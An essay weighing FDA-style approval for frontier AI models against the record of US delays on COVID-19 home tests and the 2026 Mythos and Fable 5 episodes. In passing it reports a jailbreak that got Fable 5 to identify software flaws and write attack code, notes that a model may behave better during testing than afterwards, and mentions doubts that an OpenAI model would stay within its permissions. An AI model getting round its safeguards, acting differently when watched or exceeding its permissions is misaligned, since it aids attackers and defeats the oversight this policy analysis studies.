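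If earlier approval alone had added 50 million tests a month, as many as Abbott's whole planned output, that would have been about 3.5% of the number Program C uses. The same share of 117,000 deaths is about 4,000, a rough estimate of the deaths that earlier approval might have prevented. The true number could be several times higher, because people who buy tests tend to use them when they feel ill or have met someone infected, which finds more cases than random screening. It could be lower if people ignored the results. Even 4,000 deaths would be a serious loss, but a small fraction of the loss Rinehart blames on the FDA.

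Critics can answer that companies don't build factories for products they may not be allowed to sell. Bosch says her investors lost confidence because of the FDA. Mowshowitz argued in December 2021 that legalizing tests already in use in Europe would bring in hundreds of millions more almost immediately. But he pointed out that the tests President Biden had just promised to mail would come from existing supply, and that without advance orders no company would expand production for a wave likely to end in months. The promise was for 500 million tests, or about 11 days of Program C.

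The same economists' later work supports the critics better than the 117,000 figure does. *Economic Benefits of COVID-19 Screening Tests with a Vaccine Rollout* (Atkeson, Droste and colleagues, 2020) models a program that tests every unvaccinated person every ten days. Under one set of assumptions about masks and vaccines, a program starting on 1 January 2021 prevents 36,000 deaths if the test's sensitivity is 80% and 39,000 if it is 90%. Starting a month later with the 80% test prevents only 15,000. In this model, the month's delay leads to 21,000 more deaths, seven times the 3,000 that the extra ten points of sensitivity would prevent. A regulator who expected such a program should have accepted the less sensitive test immediately.

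### Germany's faster route

Germany first allowed weaker tests and later raised its standards. Rinehart reports that in late 2020, distributors could sell a rapid test there largely by forwarding the manufacturer's documents to the state, which is close to a notification rule. After reports of poor accuracy, the government tightened its requirements in March 2021. Official tests then had to meet standards set by the medical device regulator and the Paul Ehrlich Institute, two federal bodies independent of the manufacturers. Other tests could stay on sale until their existing permissions ran out, but only certified tests were accepted for entry to shops and restaurants or qualified for public payment.

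By the end of March 2021, Germany had seven approved rapid tests and the United States had six. A month later, Germany had 27 and the United States still had six. In January 2022, during the Omicron wave, a test on Amazon cost about $3.90 in Germany and $16.66 in the United States.

Some of the gap came from the FDA's demands for evidence. Roche applied to the FDA in February 2021, the same month Germany permitted its test for home use. By midsummer the FDA had told the company that its European trials were not sufficient. Another company withdrew its application because repeating its Indian trials in the United States would have cost millions.

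But Germany also paid for tests, which gave manufacturers a reason to enter the market that they lacked in the United States, so the comparison can't separate the effects of quick approval and public money. It still shows that a government can check quality without keeping every unchecked product off the market, since Germany enforced its higher standard partly by deciding which tests would count.

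### Why a regulator may wait too long

Like the essay in Out of Control, Rinehart argues that the FDA is slow because it is blamed more for approving harmful products than for delaying useful ones. When the painkiller Vioxx proved harmful, Congress called FDA officials to testify. People who die because approval came too late rarely make headlines, and Rinehart borrows the economist Alex Tabarrok's term for them, the "invisible graveyard". So an official who wants to keep her job and protect her agency's reputation will ask for another study before approving a product.

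Rinehart finds the pattern outside COVID-19 too. The FDA took from 2005 to 2012 to approve a rapid home test for HIV, although its own research suggested the test would prevent about 4,000 infections in its first year. Rinehart also cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the stricter drug approval law of 1962 and concluded in 1973 that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. This evidence is broader than Scott Alexander's anecdotes and supports the claim that the FDA delays too much, but it doesn't prove that fear of blame is the reason.

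The best evidence about the FDA's motive comes from a reviewer who quit. He told ProPublica that he could assess an application in days, but that decisions stalled with the officials above him: "They're neither denying the bad ones or approving the good ones." Strictness alone doesn't explain this, because a strict agency would have rejected the bad ones. The FDA may also have been overloaded. In KFF Health News' *Why You Can't Find Cheap At-Home Covid Tests*, a test maker said it had heard that the agency lacked the resources to get through its thousands of emergency applications.

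Sincere distrust of home testing also played a part. In 2006 Paltiel and Rochelle Walensky, neither of whom was responsible for approving tests, warned that a poor home HIV test could undermine trust in testing. By 2020 both were advocating frequent rapid testing for COVID-19. Their earlier view suggests that doctors and public health experts distrusted home testing for reasons other than fear of blame, and an agency staffed by such people might have been slow even without that fear.

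The FDA did not always lean towards delay. It authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine within a month of the request, and more than 225 diagnostic tests by mid-December 2020. It accepted Ellume's home test even though the test gave false positives for 4% of uninfected people without symptoms. In the spring of 2020, it let antibody tests onto the market without review, with bad results. ProPublica's *Here's Why Rapid COVID Tests Are So Expensive and Hard to Find* describes the country's whole testing response, including the CDC's part in it, as "seesawing between caution and overcorrection".

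The blame theory can explain much of this if the public sometimes sees the deaths that delay causes. Everyone was waiting for a vaccine, so officials could expect to be blamed for delaying one. But in 2020 few Americans knew that cheap home tests were possible, and hardly anyone complained to the FDA about not having one. By late 2021 shops had sold out of tests, reporters were investigating, and members of Congress were pressing for more authorizations. That November the FDA lowered its requirement to 80%.

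## Does the lesson carry over to AI models?

Even if the FDA's approval requirement delayed COVID-19 tests and led to deaths, critics of an "FDA for AI" still have to show that a similar requirement would do similar harm when applied to AI models. *Out of Control* predicts that it would do more harm. A COVID test has one use, whereas the same AI model can read scans, match patients to clinical trials and find weaknesses in software, so a delay would hold back every field that wanted to use it. The paper also predicts that AI regulators would fear blame as much as FDA officials do, and that large companies would gain because they can pay for lawyers and survive a late launch, while a startup or a university laboratory can't.

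If a model stays current for only 10 to 15 months, as the critics say, a three-month review would use up 20% to 30% of its useful life. But customers would keep using the previous model during the review, so they would lose only the new model's improvements. Most American laboratories had more to lose in February 2020, when their alternative to an unapproved test was no test. The critics have a better case when a new model can do something its predecessor can't, such as finding a security flaw before criminals do.

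### Why Mowshowitz supports a gate

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote "FDA Delenda Est", discussed AI approval in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a post from early May 2026. (Prior restraint is the legal term for requiring permission before publication.) He called an approval regime for frontier models, the most capable of their time, good and eventually necessary, and perhaps necessary already. But he wanted it to cover only the leading companies' biggest models and to follow formal procedures that officials would find hard to abuse.

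He conceded that all the arguments against such a regime still apply. The public would get the benefits later, well-connected companies would get early access, and foreign customers would have more reason to avoid American models. He accepted these drawbacks because models were becoming able to break into computer systems, and defenders needed a head start. He also thought that because the technology improves exponentially, governments would have to act either too early or too late.

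The post is consistent with his attacks on the FDA, though it doesn't mention the agency. A bad home test gives some people wrong results, and keeping good tests off the shelves mostly helps the virus spread. But delaying a model that can carry out cyberattacks can give people time to repair their software.

Mowshowitz expected the government to review models badly, but if it was going to review them, he wanted it to use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and he wrote that this had not appreciably slowed them down. However, the tests were only for information, and no model could fail them. CAISI's officials would have more reason to hesitate if a model needed their approval to be released.

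### The restrictions on Mythos

Mowshowitz was reacting to a veto that the White House had just used without any written rules. In early April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of important software. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and let a limited group of organizations try it on their own systems. It then proposed adding about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House objected. Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the additional organizations without affecting the government's own use of Mythos, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had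 any legal authority over the expansion, but Anthropic complied.

On 2 June President Trump signed the order that set up voluntary testing. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners.

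On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had used prompts to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts served defensive work.

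The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests from programmers more often. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company had also made commitments to the Commerce Department about detecting security problems.

Some opponents of an FDA for AI thought this was worse than the FDA. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that the FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons Congress has listed. It must explain its objections in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to the courts. Ball doesn't want an FDA for AI, but he wants Congress to pass a law with comparable limits on officials. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from Out of Control, reached a similar conclusion. So did the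 libertarian Cato Institute, which added that OpenAI had delayed its GPT-5.6 model after a reported request from the White House.

Fable was already on sale, so in practice the government was using a stop power. Officials acted within three days, on thin evidence, although the usual worry about stop powers is that regulators will act too late. They may have acted out of fear of blame. Once Amazon had reported a specific flaw, they could expect much more blame if a criminal exploited it than for the work that Fable's users could no longer do. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts and other policies, so it might have treated another company differently.

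### Can anyone measure whether a model is safe?

Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way a developer measures a COVID test's sensitivity, by counting how many known positive samples the test detects. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving frontier models as the FDA approves drugs. Regulators know most of what can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often it happens. With a frontier model, regulators may not know what to look for, and they have no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

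Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming finds only the dangers that the testers think of. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than afterwards.

It's also unclear what a regulator would be approving. A drug is a particular molecule, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software, and either change may make it more dangerous. If an AI regulator had to approve every modified model, as the FDA did with modified COVID tests, it might soon have a similar backlog.

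The lack of a good measure could make an AI regulator even slower than the FDA. A reviewer who fears blame can always ask for another study, and without an agreed standard the developer can't show that it has done enough. The dispute over Fable is a small example. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but applying them will take far more judgment than counting positive samples did for COVID tests.

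Requiring approval might lead to better measures. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell also stress that they have not proved approval impossible. A 1906 law let the US government remove drugs from the market but not block them before sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and in 1962 companies were required to prove that their drugs worked. A government might similarly start with weaker rules for AI and require approval once it knows what to test for. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the risk that a catastrophe happens before then.

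### Harm that a recall can't undo

The FDA and test makers could withdraw faulty COVID tests. An AI company can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable. But nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are public, and switching a model off doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it. These limits are the main reason to check frontier models before release, even for someone who would have allowed COVID tests onto the market before checking them.

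But some of the danger exists before release. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug that fails its trials poses little risk of misuse while it sits on a shelf, whereas someone may steal an unreleased model. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that a small group of unauthorized users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. A government might have to regulate the training of models or the data centers that store them to prevent that kind of harm.

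A rule requiring government approval of AI models could also restrict people who are trying to make AI safer. Safety researchers can experiment freely if the government reviews only products for the public. But if training a large model requires permission, a small research group may struggle with paperwork that a company like Google can easily handle.

The June restrictions showed that defenders can be harmed too. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse them, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they use many of the same skills as attackers. Security experts feared that American companies would remove these abilities from their models to avoid punishment, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs. CyberScoop expected the new filter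 to make Fable even less useful for defensive work.

A government can reduce this problem by letting defenders use a model before the public does. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and *Out of Control* supports the idea. But the White House refused when Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access.

### When delay is the aim

Some people agree with critics that the FDA is slow, and want an FDA for AI for that reason. They argue that if more capable models could kill everyone, and nobody yet knows how to make them safe, then delays from forms and committee meetings would give researchers more time to work on safety. On this view, a badly run agency would do nearly as well as a good one. The argument is much weaker if only one country slows down. Its supporters reply that governments tend to copy each other's regulations, and that even a few extra years would be worth having.

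Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took a more moderate position in the discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He agreed that regulation often goes badly, but he thought it was even more dangerous not to regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He compared regulating AGI to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He favored only some kinds of regulation, and at a minimum he proposed that companies should report publicly what their internal systems can do.

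Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that the rules needed to satisfy the most worried people might themselves cause a catastrophe. Such rules could lead to totalitarianism, or give control of AI to governments that were worse than companies at making it safe. If he is right, an AI regulator would be more dangerous than the FDA's history suggests, because the worst the FDA can do is keep useful products from patients.

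### What would make the delay worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how large a danger would justify an approval gate. The figures are illustrative. Let *C* be the cost of delaying a model, *p* the chance that the gate prevents a disaster, and *H* the harm that the disaster would do. The gate is worth having if

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a review takes three months and each month of delay costs society $10 billion, so that *C* is $30 billion. If *p* is 0.1%, the review is justified only if the disaster would do more than $30 trillion of harm, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. If *p* is 1%, the harm must exceed $3 trillion.

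*p* is easy to overestimate because it is smaller than the chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose 2% of models would cause a disaster and the review catches half of them. Then *p* is 1%. If a rival's model would have caused half of the prevented disasters anyway, *p* falls to 0.5%, and the harm must exceed $6 trillion to justify the review. Poor tests weaken the case for requiring approval, and so do foreign developers who don't have to obey the requirement.

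The cost of delay is just as uncertain. If delay cost $100 billion a month, the disaster would have to be ten times as bad to justify the same review.

For COVID-19 home tests, the same reasoning supports the FDA's critics. A bad test could do only limited harm, while every month of delay did a lot of harm because of the epidemic. Someone can therefore oppose the FDA's caution over tests and still support requiring approval for frontier models, but only if they think that a disaster costing trillions is possible and that reviewers have a reasonable chance of preventing it.

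In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Matthew Barnett did a similar calculation in lives. About 0.7% of people die in an ordinary year. If AI could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a very generous assumption, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for people who care mostly about those now living, but he thought a year's pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett doubted that any policy could improve the odds that much, because he put the total risk at not much more than 10%.

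### The proposals of 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, wants AI models to go through an approval process like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). In a podcast that October, he said that a drug company must persuade the FDA before it sells a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) that OpenAI had just shelved its latest model because of doubts about whether the model would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, but under Hinton's rule a less careful company would also have to satisfy a regulator.

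Anthropic's proposals would give the government less control. That October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. It proposed outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

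| Proposal | Kind of rule | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, October 2026 | Approval gate | The model stays off the market |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Stop power | The company may release the model |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Stop power over training, with a fixed wait | Training continues, and the wait runs out |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary testing | The company may release the model |

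The executive order is stronger in practice than on paper. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow time for the voluntary testing. After the dispute over Fable, Ball wrote that leading companies now needed the government's explicit permission, whatever the order said. Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) reported that officials had still not settled what counted as a frontier model in late July.

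The difficulty of measuring safety can make gates too strict and stop powers too weak. Hinton's rule requires the developer to prove that its model is safe, so good models may wait indefinitely if nobody knows how to prove that. Anthropic's draft bill instead requires the government to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, and dangerous models will go on sale if nobody knows how to do so.

Amodei's fixed wait avoids the FDA's worst habit, because officials can't prolong it by putting off a decision. It also gives outside testers time to look for problems. But if they find nothing conclusive in 90 days, the company may go ahead, and the government has to decide based on the evidence it has whether to use its power to block the model.
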